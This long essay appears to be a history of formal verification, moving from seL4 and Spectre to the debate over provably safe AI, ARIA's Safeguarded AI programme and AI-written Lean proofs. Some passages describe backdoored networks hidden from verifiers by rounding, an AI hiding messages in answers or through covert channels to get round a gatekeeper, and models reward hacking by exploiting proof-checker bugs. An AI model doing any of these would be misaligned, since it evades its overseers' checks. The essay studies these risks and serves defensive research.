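A proof can show that the program never reads past the end of the array data. But a processor that predicts the check will succeed may read data[x] before the check finishes, even when x is too large, and use the value to fetch an entry of the table. The processor discards the result once the check fails, but the entry stays in the cache, a small fast memory. An attacker can time how quickly each entry loads to find out which one the processor fetched, and so learn the secret value of data[x]. Meltdown used a related weakness to let an ordinary program read the operating system's own memory on many processors.

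Proofs that a program computes correctly still held after Spectre, because every variable still ends up with the right value. Spectre instead undermined proofs about secrecy. Cryptographers had proved that certain programs do not reveal their keys through timing, but most of those proofs assumed that a processor runs only the instructions the program calls for. Because real processors also run others, Spectre could make a program leak even though the program satisfied the theorem.

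seL4's published assumptions had already excluded timing from the proof of confidentiality. The theorem therefore survived, but a customer who wanted to keep secrets on an affected processor still had a problem, and had to rely on other defences. HACMS had also assumed correct hardware, so six weeks of attacks on the helicopter would not have tested this assumption.

### The quarrel over lean-zip

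A smaller case from April 2026 started an argument about how to report such bugs. lean-zip is a version of the common compression library zlib, written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Its main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. With help from the AI model Claude, a programming-languages researcher tested the library by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs. The title of the resulting blog post said that Lean had proved the program correct and that the author had then found a bug.

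There were two bugs. A malformed archive could make the program run out of memory and crash, because nobody had specified or verified the part that reads archives. The main theorem could not have prevented this, since it concerns data that the library itself has compressed, and an attacker can write an archive by hand. The second bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proof had wrongly assumed that the runtime was correct. The developers fixed the overflow quickly.

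Critics online called the title misleading because they had expected a fault in the proof, or even in Lean's kernel, which would have cast doubt on many other results. One compared the post to announcing that a test suite had "proved" a program free of bugs, and then finding a bug in a file that the tests did not cover. The author replied that the whole compiled program is a fair target, because someone who loses money through a buffer overflow will not care which part contained it. Others thought that the critics were right from a programmer's point of view and the author was right from a user's.

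The critics are right about the title. "Proved correct" was true only of certain functions, and leaving this out of a title is the same mistake as leaving it out of an advertisement. In the body of the post, however, the author said plainly that both bugs lay outside what the proofs covered. UNSW did not make the limits of its seL4 proof as clear in its press release. The author's main point also stands, because people run whole programs. The overflow was worth reporting whatever the title, because it affected more than lean-zip.

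### How much the proofs helped

Outside testers found no case where the code violated the theorem proved about it in CompCert's verified passes, the protocols of the three distributed systems, or the proved part of lean-zip. This record is good but short, and these few studies are too different from one another to give the failure rate for proofs that Littlewood and Strigini wanted.

It is also hard to separate the effect of proof from the effects of other changes made alongside it. The HACMS engineers gave the quadcopter a new processor and a new operating system, rewrote much of its software in a language that prevents memory errors, and made it reject messages without proper credentials. Some of these changes would have stopped many attacks without any proof. The partition test is better evidence for the proof of seL4, because the attackers were already inside the mission computer and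 seL4 had to keep them out of the computer's security-critical code. But an unverified kernel might also have kept them out for six weeks, and nobody ran that comparison.

Most of the remaining faults were in specifications, in models of the hardware or network, and in the unverified code that connects a proved component to everything else. This is partly to be expected, since a proof removes faults only from the part it covers, but a buyer can use the pattern to decide where to spend a testing budget. The code at these boundaries is usually much shorter than the whole system, and Fonseca's tool found most of the known bugs there without requiring anyone to understand the proofs.

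## The dispute over provably safe AI, from 2017

Engineers wrote the kernels and compilers described in the last section line by line and could explain what each part was for, but nobody can do that for the thousands or billions of numbers in a neural network. Once training stops, though, the network is a fixed formula, so people can prove theorems about it. Researchers have done this for small networks since 2017. Some of them have also claimed that proof is the only way to make powerful AI systems safe.

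### Collision-avoidance networks

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford published *Reluplex*, a method for proving properties of neural networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into 0. They tried the method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

The prototype had 45 networks for different situations. Each took five numbers, such as the distance between two aircraft and their speeds, and scored five pieces of advice, including "strong left" and "clear of conflict" (no turn needed). The prototype gave the advice with the lowest score. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 adjustable numbers.

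One property was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they checked, over the whole stated range of distances and speeds. Another property required one network to output either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was far above or below and the previous advice was "weak left". Reluplex found a case where the network output neither.

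A network with two ReLUs shows how such a proof works. Suppose it computes

> y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

and the property is that y never exceeds 1. Each ReLU is either passing its number on or giving 0, which leaves three possible cases:

- if x is at most 0, both ReLUs give 0, so y = 0;
- if x is between 0 and 1, only the first is active, so y = x;
- if x is above 1, both are active, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

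A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when the other constraints do not determine which case applies. It still ran out of time on one property for 4 of the 45 networks.

### The rounding flaw

The small proof above is correct for exact numbers. But computers often store a network's numbers in 32 bits, and just above 16,777,216 that format can store only even whole numbers. Let x be 16,777,218. Then x − 1 should be 16,777,217, which the machine can't store, so it rounds to 16,777,216. The network's answer is 16,777,218 − 16,777,216 = 2, which is above the theorem's upper limit of 1 for y. Binary search also failed because its proof was about ideal numbers and the program used the machine's.

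Two papers in 2021 showed that this could matter for real verifiers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found images that a verifier only just accepted as safe from small alterations, then found altered copies, within the permitted limit, that the image classifier got wrong. Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network with a back door and gave some of its units weights of such different sizes that rounding hid the back door from a leading verifier. Slightly changing the weights defeated this trick, but Zombori's team expected that others would work.

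Verifiers can allow for rounding by computing a safe range around each number. In 2025 Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity argued, in *No Soundness in the Real World*, that this still does not cover a deployed network, because different hardware may add numbers in different orders and the order can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 gives 16,777,216 if the machine adds from left to right, because each 1 is lost to rounding, but 16,777,218 if it adds the two 1s first. The researchers built networks that detect such details and misbehave only in a chosen setting, and these networks fooled every verifier tested.

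If nobody has tampered with a network, rounding probably changes its answer only for inputs that were already close to the boundary between two answers, so the flaw matters little to an honest developer. It matters much more to a buyer who relies on a proof to check a network from an untrusted supplier, which is when a proof would be most useful.

Size is the greater obstacle. Competitions for these tools have included an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers, but the tools only had to check how it handled slight changes to a given picture. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls a model with a few billion "very small" and says it is still far beyond what the tools can usefully handle. A model with three billion would be more than 200,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library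 used by about a million programmers. He likes formal verification but complains that papers on AI safety claim too much for it.

### Two versions of the larger claim

The advocates mostly agree with him about size. They plan to put a checker between the AI and the world, so that nobody has to prove anything about the AI's billions of parameters.

In 2023, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out one version in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match a human expert at any task. They wanted computers, networks and laboratory machines to act only when given a proof that the action obeys the rules. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in one place or for a limited time.

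Omohundro calls the checker a gatekeeper. The AI may run any computation, but it has to deliver a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little computation, and blocks the solution if the check fails. The AI-written proofs about SymCrypt already work this way.

David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors published the second version, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in 2024. The co-authors included Tegmark, Omohundro, Barrett and Jeannette Wing, who had ridiculed claims that an entire system is correct. Their design has three parts. A *world model* describes the effects of each action the AI might take, a *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the AI's output meets the specification according to the model. These correspond to M, P and the proof checker in the first section.

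The 2024 paper grades each part by rigour. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives examples of what a verifier might deliver:

- **A yes-or-no proof.** Two subsystems will never run at the same time.
- **A proved limit on a probability.** There is at most a 1% chance that a part will get hotter than 15°C. This is level 8 or 9 on the paper's scale.
- **A proof that an estimate will converge.** With enough computing, the estimated risk would settle at a correct limit, which the developers currently expect to be 1%. This is level 6 or 7. Nobody can yet rely on the 1%, because the computation may have missed some way of failing.

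The two papers differ more in wording than in design. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro claimed that provable safety would soon be feasible and was the only path that guarantees control. The 2024 paper describes a "family" of approaches that give "high-assurance quantitative" guarantees, and a probability can count as a guarantee. Ammann, who co-wrote it, makes the even more modest claim that the approach is worth serious investment but may fail, and would not solve every problem with AI. One reader who works on the approach thought "guaranteed" was the wrong word for a method that adds one imperfect layer of defence to others.

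But Omohundro still defended the strong form of the claim in 2025. Commenting on Ammann's reply, he wrote that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find every flaw, and that any effective approach must therefore use formal methods. He also blamed the 1979 attack on program proofs for setting computer science back by decades. That is hard to reconcile with how much labour such proofs still took thirty years later, when researchers verified seL4. His main argument is better, since an attacker can search for rare faults that ordinary users never meet. Even if it shows that people need proofs, it doesn't show that they can get them for a system that acts in the physical world.

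### Whether any model of the world is good enough

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is mainly about this gap. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for biology, or for a road with people on it. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. The proof covered bugs in the program but not the physics of landing or defective transistors. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and by one analysis software accounted for about 20% of the risk. By that estimate, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

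Ammann accepts that a guarantee is only ever about a model. Her answer is that the model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. A model that says "the temperature stays below 50" does not predict the temperature, but if it is true, anything proved from it is true as well. Formal-methods researchers call this a *sound overapproximation*:

> If model M allows everything the real system can do, and property P holds in everything M allows, then P holds for the real system.

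This also answers another of Dickson's objections, that nobody could measure the starting state of the world in enough detail. He cites a Google project that mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, a rate at which a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. A model that only sets limits doesn't need such a map, so Ammann is right that Dickson asks for more precision than a safety proof requires.

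The first half of the rule is harder to satisfy. A verifier can check that P holds in everything M allows, but whether M allows everything the real system can do is an empirical question. Fetzer made the same point about programs in 1988. Designers have been wrong about what even artificial systems can do, as the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi and the Spectre flaws showed. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful, sound models are feasible.

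That goes too far, because engineers do have such models for some machines. Omohundro's example is bridges, of which there are about five million in the world. Engineers have precise rules for building them, and a proof checker could confirm that a bridge designed by an AI follows those rules. This would be useful, but the rules deserve trust because engineers spent centuries correcting them after failures, and because engineers can add extra steel to cover what they don't know. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than today's, and there is no obvious way to add a similar safety margin to them.

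Ammann's best technical suggestion removes the need to predict the AI by using two controllers, a capable one that nobody has verified and a simple one that engineers understand. Before each step, a checker tests only whether the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. If it could not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

Take a robot vehicle driving at 20 metres per second towards a wall, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second. To stop it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the checker runs ten times a second, the vehicle covers 2 metres between checks:

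- at 43 metres from the wall, another step would leave 41 metres, so the AI may continue;
- at 41 metres, another step would leave 39, so the brakes take over.

The vehicle stops with a metre to spare, whatever the AI commands. But if the brakes slow it by only 4 metres per second per second on a wet road, it needs 50 metres to stop and hits the wall. The HACMS red team found a weakness of this kind in a real ground vehicle.

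For such cases Ammann adds a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious mode when they differ. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful if the guarantee is conditional, because the monitor can check whether the condition holds. It might detect weak brakes the first time the vehicle slows down, though perhaps not in time if the vehicle first brakes at the wall. In June, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced a proof extending Kurt Gödel's incompleteness logic to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

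Dickson also predicted that any guarantees would last only for short periods. Ammann replies that a short guarantee is enough if the system must earn a new one before it continues. This works for the vehicle, where each check is a yes or no. It works less well for probabilities, because small risks add up. If the proved limit is a 1% chance of disaster per day, the limit after 100 days is 100%, which rules nothing out. If the risk were actually 1% each day, and each day's risk were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. A short-term limit therefore has to be far stricter than the long-term risk people would accept.

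### Who defines harm

A specification has to define harm, and both critics used DNA synthesis to show how hard this is. Dickson thought that predicting a new virus's effects on a person would require simulating the whole body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading group had simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds estimated that a machine able to prove that the DNA it made was harmless would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

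Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had instead proposed that a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences, and that the machine provably make only those. The 2023 paper's own example, machines that cannot make *certain* pathogens, is closer to this than to what the critics attacked. The theorem then becomes manageable, but it is no longer about harm. It shows that the machine follows a list, just as the Bell–LaPadula theorem showed that a computer followed three rules. In both cases, somebody else has to decide whether the rules are good enough. The board would have to consider, for example, whether a customer could join several permitted sequences into a forbidden one.

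Ammann's proposal is more ambitious. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution. She admits that even this is too hard at present. Dickson had also named a second danger, DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells with a gene-editing tool. Such DNA could pass Ammann's check and still do harm, because it does not need to get past the cell surface on its own.

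Other harms are even harder to define. Dickson asks how anyone would specify that a chatbot never misinforms, when a genuine photograph can mislead if someone posts it out of context. Ammann concedes this point. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open, and she doesn't think it suits problems that depend on what particular people do. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well.

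The specification must also deal with an AI that tries to get round it, for example by hiding a message in the details of a correct answer. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give it or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, its choice among them could carry 10 bits. A reader pointed out that the AI could also send information through its response time or power use. Designers of secure operating systems could slow down these covert channels but never fully close them.

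Among the critics' objections, the one about specifications has the most support from earlier cases. The all-zeros sorting program, System Z and the inconsistent definitions in SIFT all came from specialists defining far simpler things than harm. Ammann replies, fairly, that every approach to AI safety requires people to say what they want, and that a formal specification at least lets others inspect it. This supports preferring written specifications, but only weakly supports calling the result guaranteed.

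### Whether the proof is about this machine

Dickson's last objection is that a buyer cannot tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. The chips might have manufacturing defects or a hidden back door. People who use a chatbot over the internet have no way of knowing what is at the other end.

Earlier cases support his point, though they involved no hidden back door. SRI's proof was not about the SIFT program on NASA's computer, and VIPER's block model existed in two versions. Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, and tamper-resistant hardware to confirm what is running. This is practical for software, since a digital fingerprint of the verified program would have exposed the mismatch in SIFT at once. For hardware, she acknowledges, people must still trust that nobody has altered the confirming device. Dickson concludes that physical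 guarantees would need constant inspection, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept.

### Moving the trust around

Hatfield-Dodds complains more generally that a proof relative to a world model has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody must now show that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it will.

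He is right that the trust moves, as it has with every proof in this history. Moving it can still be worthwhile, as Granite's short list of trusted items shows. A world model offers the same benefit only if it is shorter and easier to check than the thing it replaces. That seems likely for a power grid and very unlikely for a society of people talking to an AI. Listing what could go wrong is also a large part of writing a specification, so the two kinds of work compete less than he suggests.

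In a later comment under Ammann's post, he wrote that advocates describe closed and well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but say that the world needs rigorous guarantees for AI in general when discussing importance. He allowed that different people often say the two things, and he called the programme "vaporware". Another reader thought this unfair less than a year after the 2024 paper, when projects to test the idea had only just received money.

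Both remarks are reasonable, and the first is harder to answer. If the method excludes natural language, it excludes most of what people now do with AI. One reader asked what share of economically valuable work would be left, but nobody on the page gave a figure. Ammann says the method is for AI capable enough to manipulate people or copy itself out of a laboratory, but not enough to discover and exploit new physics. Such a system would have to work behind a gatekeeper, on tasks that somebody can specify, while competing with systems that are allowed to talk to anyone.

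### Having AI write the program

Tegmark has also suggested replacing the network with a program that can be proved correct. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, he described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted the network's method into a Python program. The researchers then proved, in a verification language called Dafny, that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example. In 2024, Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tested the first step, turning networks into programs, on 62 simple tasks, and it worked for 32.

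A more direct route is to give an AI model a formal specification and have it write both the program and the proof. Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *A benchmark for vericoding*, using 12,504 specifications:

| Language | Specifications | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The rates come from different sets of problems, so they cannot be used to rank the languages. The rates are also out of date. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company's model Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

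This bears on another of Dickson's predictions, that major help from AI would come only with superintelligence, if at all, and therefore too late. In 2024 he already granted that AI was likely to help with theorem proving, but he thought the difficulty lay in models and specifications. Ammann expected AI assistants to help there too, by suggesting parts of a model and producing surprising counterexamples for people to examine. Events have favoured the optimists about proofs of software, but have settled much less about models of the physical world, and in the benchmark people supplied the specifications in advance. Nobody can yet replace the network that recognises runways with a proved program, because that task has no specification, whereas addition can be specified in one line.

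In the same talk, Tegmark concluded that AGI "without quantitative safety bounds at least" should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The comparison supports a numerical limit on risk better than it supports proof, because companies establish a drug's risks by testing it on people.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was supposed to be the largest public test of these ideas. Dalrymple directs it, and Ammann is its technical specialist. Its Technical Area 1 was to build the language and tools for writing world models and checking proofs. Technical Area 2 was to develop AI systems that could use those tools, and so produce a general gatekeeper workflow.

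In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main phase of Technical Area 2 shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models were improving faster than the programme's designers had expected, and would probably soon have the necessary abilities without ARIA's money. He already thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. ARIA instead widened Technical Area 1 from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents.

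The £18 million meant for training AI models, almost a third of the programme's budget, went to the tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* gives a second reason: "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". This damages the original plan more than the first reason does, because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems that people put behind it. Omohundro has said that his long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proved infrastructure. Faster AI progress makes the proofs easier to produce, but it doesn't give competitors a reason to accept them.

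The programme now aims to make society more resilient to attack. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration is a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet. He cites HACMS as evidence that verified software can be made "meaningfully secure". That fairly summarises the red team's results, and is more careful than Ammann's statement that HACMS showed formal methods could feasibly "eliminate all exploitable bugs". Draper had written in its final report that vulnerabilities remained. Kathleen Fisher, who first managed HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

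ARIA also plans to release its tools openly so that AI companies can train models on them. Dalrymple argues that it is much harder for a model to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. A proof does cover every case, but a model could still satisfy a careless specification with a useless program, as the professor's student did with the magic square.

On 20 May 2026 ARIA issued *Safeguarded AI*, a call for proposals in cybersecurity. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, each successful team will receive between £2.5 million and £3.5 million to build a security product, which AI will verify and a separate red team will attack with AI tools. This would be the kind of demonstration project Hatfield-Dodds had asked for in place of more papers, although it would test proofs about software rather than about an AI system's behaviour. Readers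 of Ammann's post disagreed about whether such work counts as AI safety. One thought that better software security would be great but was "not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that AI companies are nowhere near able to stop a determined government from stealing their models. This reader argued that if a company hoped to use a powerful AI to slow the race to superintelligence, a thief could use a stolen copy to defeat the plan.

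## Proofs written by AI and the failures of proof checkers in 2026

ARIA dropped its plan to fund proof-writing AI because it expected commercial models to learn to write proofs anyway, and in 2026 they did. Hales (2026) lists some milestones in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. In March the company Math Inc. used AI to turn the sphere-packing proof for 24 dimensions into about 500,000 lines of Lean, roughly a week after announcing the eight-dimensional case. In May a group at Meta did the same for large parts of 26 textbooks. Researchers call this process *autoformalisation*, in which an AI reads a proof written for people and produces one that software can check.

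Referees had been unable to check Hales's Kepler proof thoroughly, and the formal version took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Its AI agents had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. A person reading one line per second, eight hours a day, would need about 450 working days to finish. Line counts from different systems are hard to compare, and AI tends to write long proofs. Pruning later cut the 24-dimensional proof to about 200,000 lines, but no plausible pruning would make the Fermat proof short enough for a referee to read.

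Even running the checker took some effort. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena Project blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains that Anthropic asked him to look at the Fermat code, but his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

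In 1979 W. D. Maurer answered complaints about unreadable proofs by predicting that people would trust verifiers as they trust compilers. With proofs of this length, people have little choice but to trust the verifier. They can still examine the checker and the statement it checked, and in 2026 both needed examining.

### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

AI models also became good at finding bugs in proof checkers. A single contradiction is enough to ruin a checker's guarantee, and in March 2026 a researcher using Claude derived seven in Rocq, whose kernel the Granite processor proof relies on. The researcher found none in Lean's official kernel, though Lean's good record ended in July.

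The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof", which both Lean's official kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted.

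Lean's creator explained the bug in a report published a week later, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The official kernel skipped a check on part of a certain kind of data-type definition, so it could accept a malformed definition and then a proof of a contradiction that relied on it. This was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The part of Lean that people normally use would have rejected the definition before it reached the kernel, so users were unlikely to trigger the bug by accident.

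On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. nanoda made the check that the official kernel skipped, but the version used was a week old and skipped a different one, a bug its developers had already fixed. The disproof relied on both missing checks, so both programs accepted it. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had become available.

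Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI employee, then helped Lean's developers search for more bugs with an AI that specialises in cybersecurity. It found further mistakes in the official kernel, all since fixed, and nanoda caught every one. In September the security firm Trail of Bits reported that a bug in Lean's low-level code for handling text had made Lean display a nonsensical few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked (Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*). The kernel was not at fault this time, but anyone who relies on the result Lean shows on screen also relies on the software that displays it.

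### Whether a second checker helps

Lawrence Paulson, the Isabelle researcher, thought the Collatz episode showed that independent checkers add little. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case where one had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either when the first one breaks down. He prefers a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, which is where the July bug was. Isabelle's developers derive such types from a few basic axioms outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a contradiction.

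Paulson works on Isabelle, a competing system, and acknowledges that it has had soundness bugs too. His argument for small kernels is good. His claim about independent checkers was out of date within two days, when de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further bugs. Paulson could reply that people had gone looking for those bugs, and that nanoda had not yet exposed a false theorem that anyone believed.

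De Moura draws the opposite lesson from July, that checking a proof with two programs still works if users keep both up to date. The false proof needed a separate bug in each program, and the developers of one had already fixed theirs. That is true, but it depends on the checkers failing in different places. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program showed that programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Here too, a third checker, lean4lean, contained the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Independent checkers also give less protection against a deliberate attack. A proof will rarely trigger two unrelated bugs by chance, but a person or an AI model that knows about both can write one that does.

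Lean's developers have since tried to rule out such bugs by proof. Lean now comes with four extra checkers, and users can run all of them with one command (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a contradiction. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make the program run incorrectly, so Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into Rust. He used Aeneas, the tool from the SymCrypt project, to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm.

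This is circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. Harvey Abramson had asked in 1979 why anyone should believe a verifier that had verified itself. The circularity is less serious than it looks, because users would be misled only if the official kernel had a bug that the con-leche proof happened to exploit, and anyone can recheck that proof with nanoda. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) also moves in the direction Paulson wanted, by describing a tool that builds Lean's complicated data types out of a handful of basic ones.

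In November Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, and people who rushed to check it used con-leche, one of the new checkers. It can check Lean's whole mathematical library, 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. The largest proofs are the hardest for people to read, but de Moura warns that the current way of running outside checkers does not scale to them. His examples are the Fermat proof, at 13 million lines, and another project with more than 50 million.

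Some people expect AI models to start cheating by exploiting bugs in proof checkers. Companies train models to prove theorems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its answer, so a model that finds a bug can get the reward without proving the theorem. One party to a bet described in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* expects this to happen because such training "consistently produces models that cheat". De Moura's slides make the same point and call the kernel's soundness essential for AI safety (de Moura, in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*). By 3 December Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody had asked it to. That is reassuring, but a successful exploit could have gone unnoticed because the proof would look checked.

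### What OpenAI's Lean code covered

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Its models had worked on each result for an average of three hours, according to the mathematician Benjamin Friedman's essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). A specialist who took a week to read each paper would need about 14 years to read them all.

Several figures for the checked part are in circulation. Some come from Buzzard and others from DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a new attack by the two surviving authors of the 1979 paper:

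| Figure | What it counts | Given by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 722 | Papers in the release | Both |
| 372 | Open problems that OpenAI says it solved fully or partly | DeMillo and Lipton |
| About 325 | Papers with some Lean code ("around 45%") | Buzzard |
| 290 | Results with Lean code | Buzzard, later in the same post |
| About 38 | Results among the 290 whose code does not contain the paper's main theorem | Buzzard |
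| 162 | Papers that OpenAI called machine-verified | DeMillo and Lipton |

Most of these figures do not conflict because they measure different things, but Buzzard's 45% does not quite match his 290, which is 40% of the papers. Subtracting 38 from 290 leaves 252, not 162. The figure of 162 may include only papers whose main result OpenAI considered fully checked, but DeMillo and Lipton do not define it. By any of these counts, more than half of the papers came with no Lean code.

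One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from section 5. Buzzard calls even that an impressive achievement and stresses that OpenAI never said the code covered every paper's main theorem. He thinks the company probably published while some of the formal proofs were unfinished. He has no particular reason to expect problems in the rest, but says nobody has yet gone through it systematically.

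OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the checking helped. About 60% of the papers had no Lean code, so three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in five.

A tool called Comparator deals with part of the problem. Someone first writes a "challenge", a Lean file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and Comparator tests whether a submitted solution proves exactly that theorem. In de Moura's small example, the challenge requires a number and a proof that it is greater than 37, and a solution supplies 38 and the proof. This stops a prover from changing the theorem unnoticed, but it doesn't help if the challenge states the wrong theorem.

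Smaller publishers overstate their results too. After reading Buzzard's post, the owners of a website with 26 Lean files checked their own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved (Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*).

### Statements that nobody can check quickly

Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state wrongly in Lean, even though its statement takes only two lines. In an example from the Xena Project, the theorem is stated for all natural numbers a, b and c. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a theorem weaker is more dangerous because the theorem can still be proved.

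*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) gives a toy example of the second kind. Suppose a library defines IsPrime(p) to mean that p is prime and greater than 3. It can then include a correct proof that every such p leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumes that IsPrime(p) means only that p is prime will wrongly believe this of 2 and 3 as well.

In Lean, the Moonshine theorem is a short statement that the symmetries of a particular algebraic object form the Monster, an enormous finite group, and that a series attached to the object is a well-known function minus 744. To understand the statement, a reader has to find out how two separate AI-written libraries define the object, its symmetries, the Monster and the function. The libraries used different versions of Lean and represented one of the key objects differently, so Guu had to prove that the two representations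 agree. When people skip such reviews, they build new theorems on definitions whose meaning nobody has checked, which Guu calls "semantic debt".

In October the company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considered Axiom's proof itself the best evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. His reasoning is sound for this theorem, which says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore impossible to prove.

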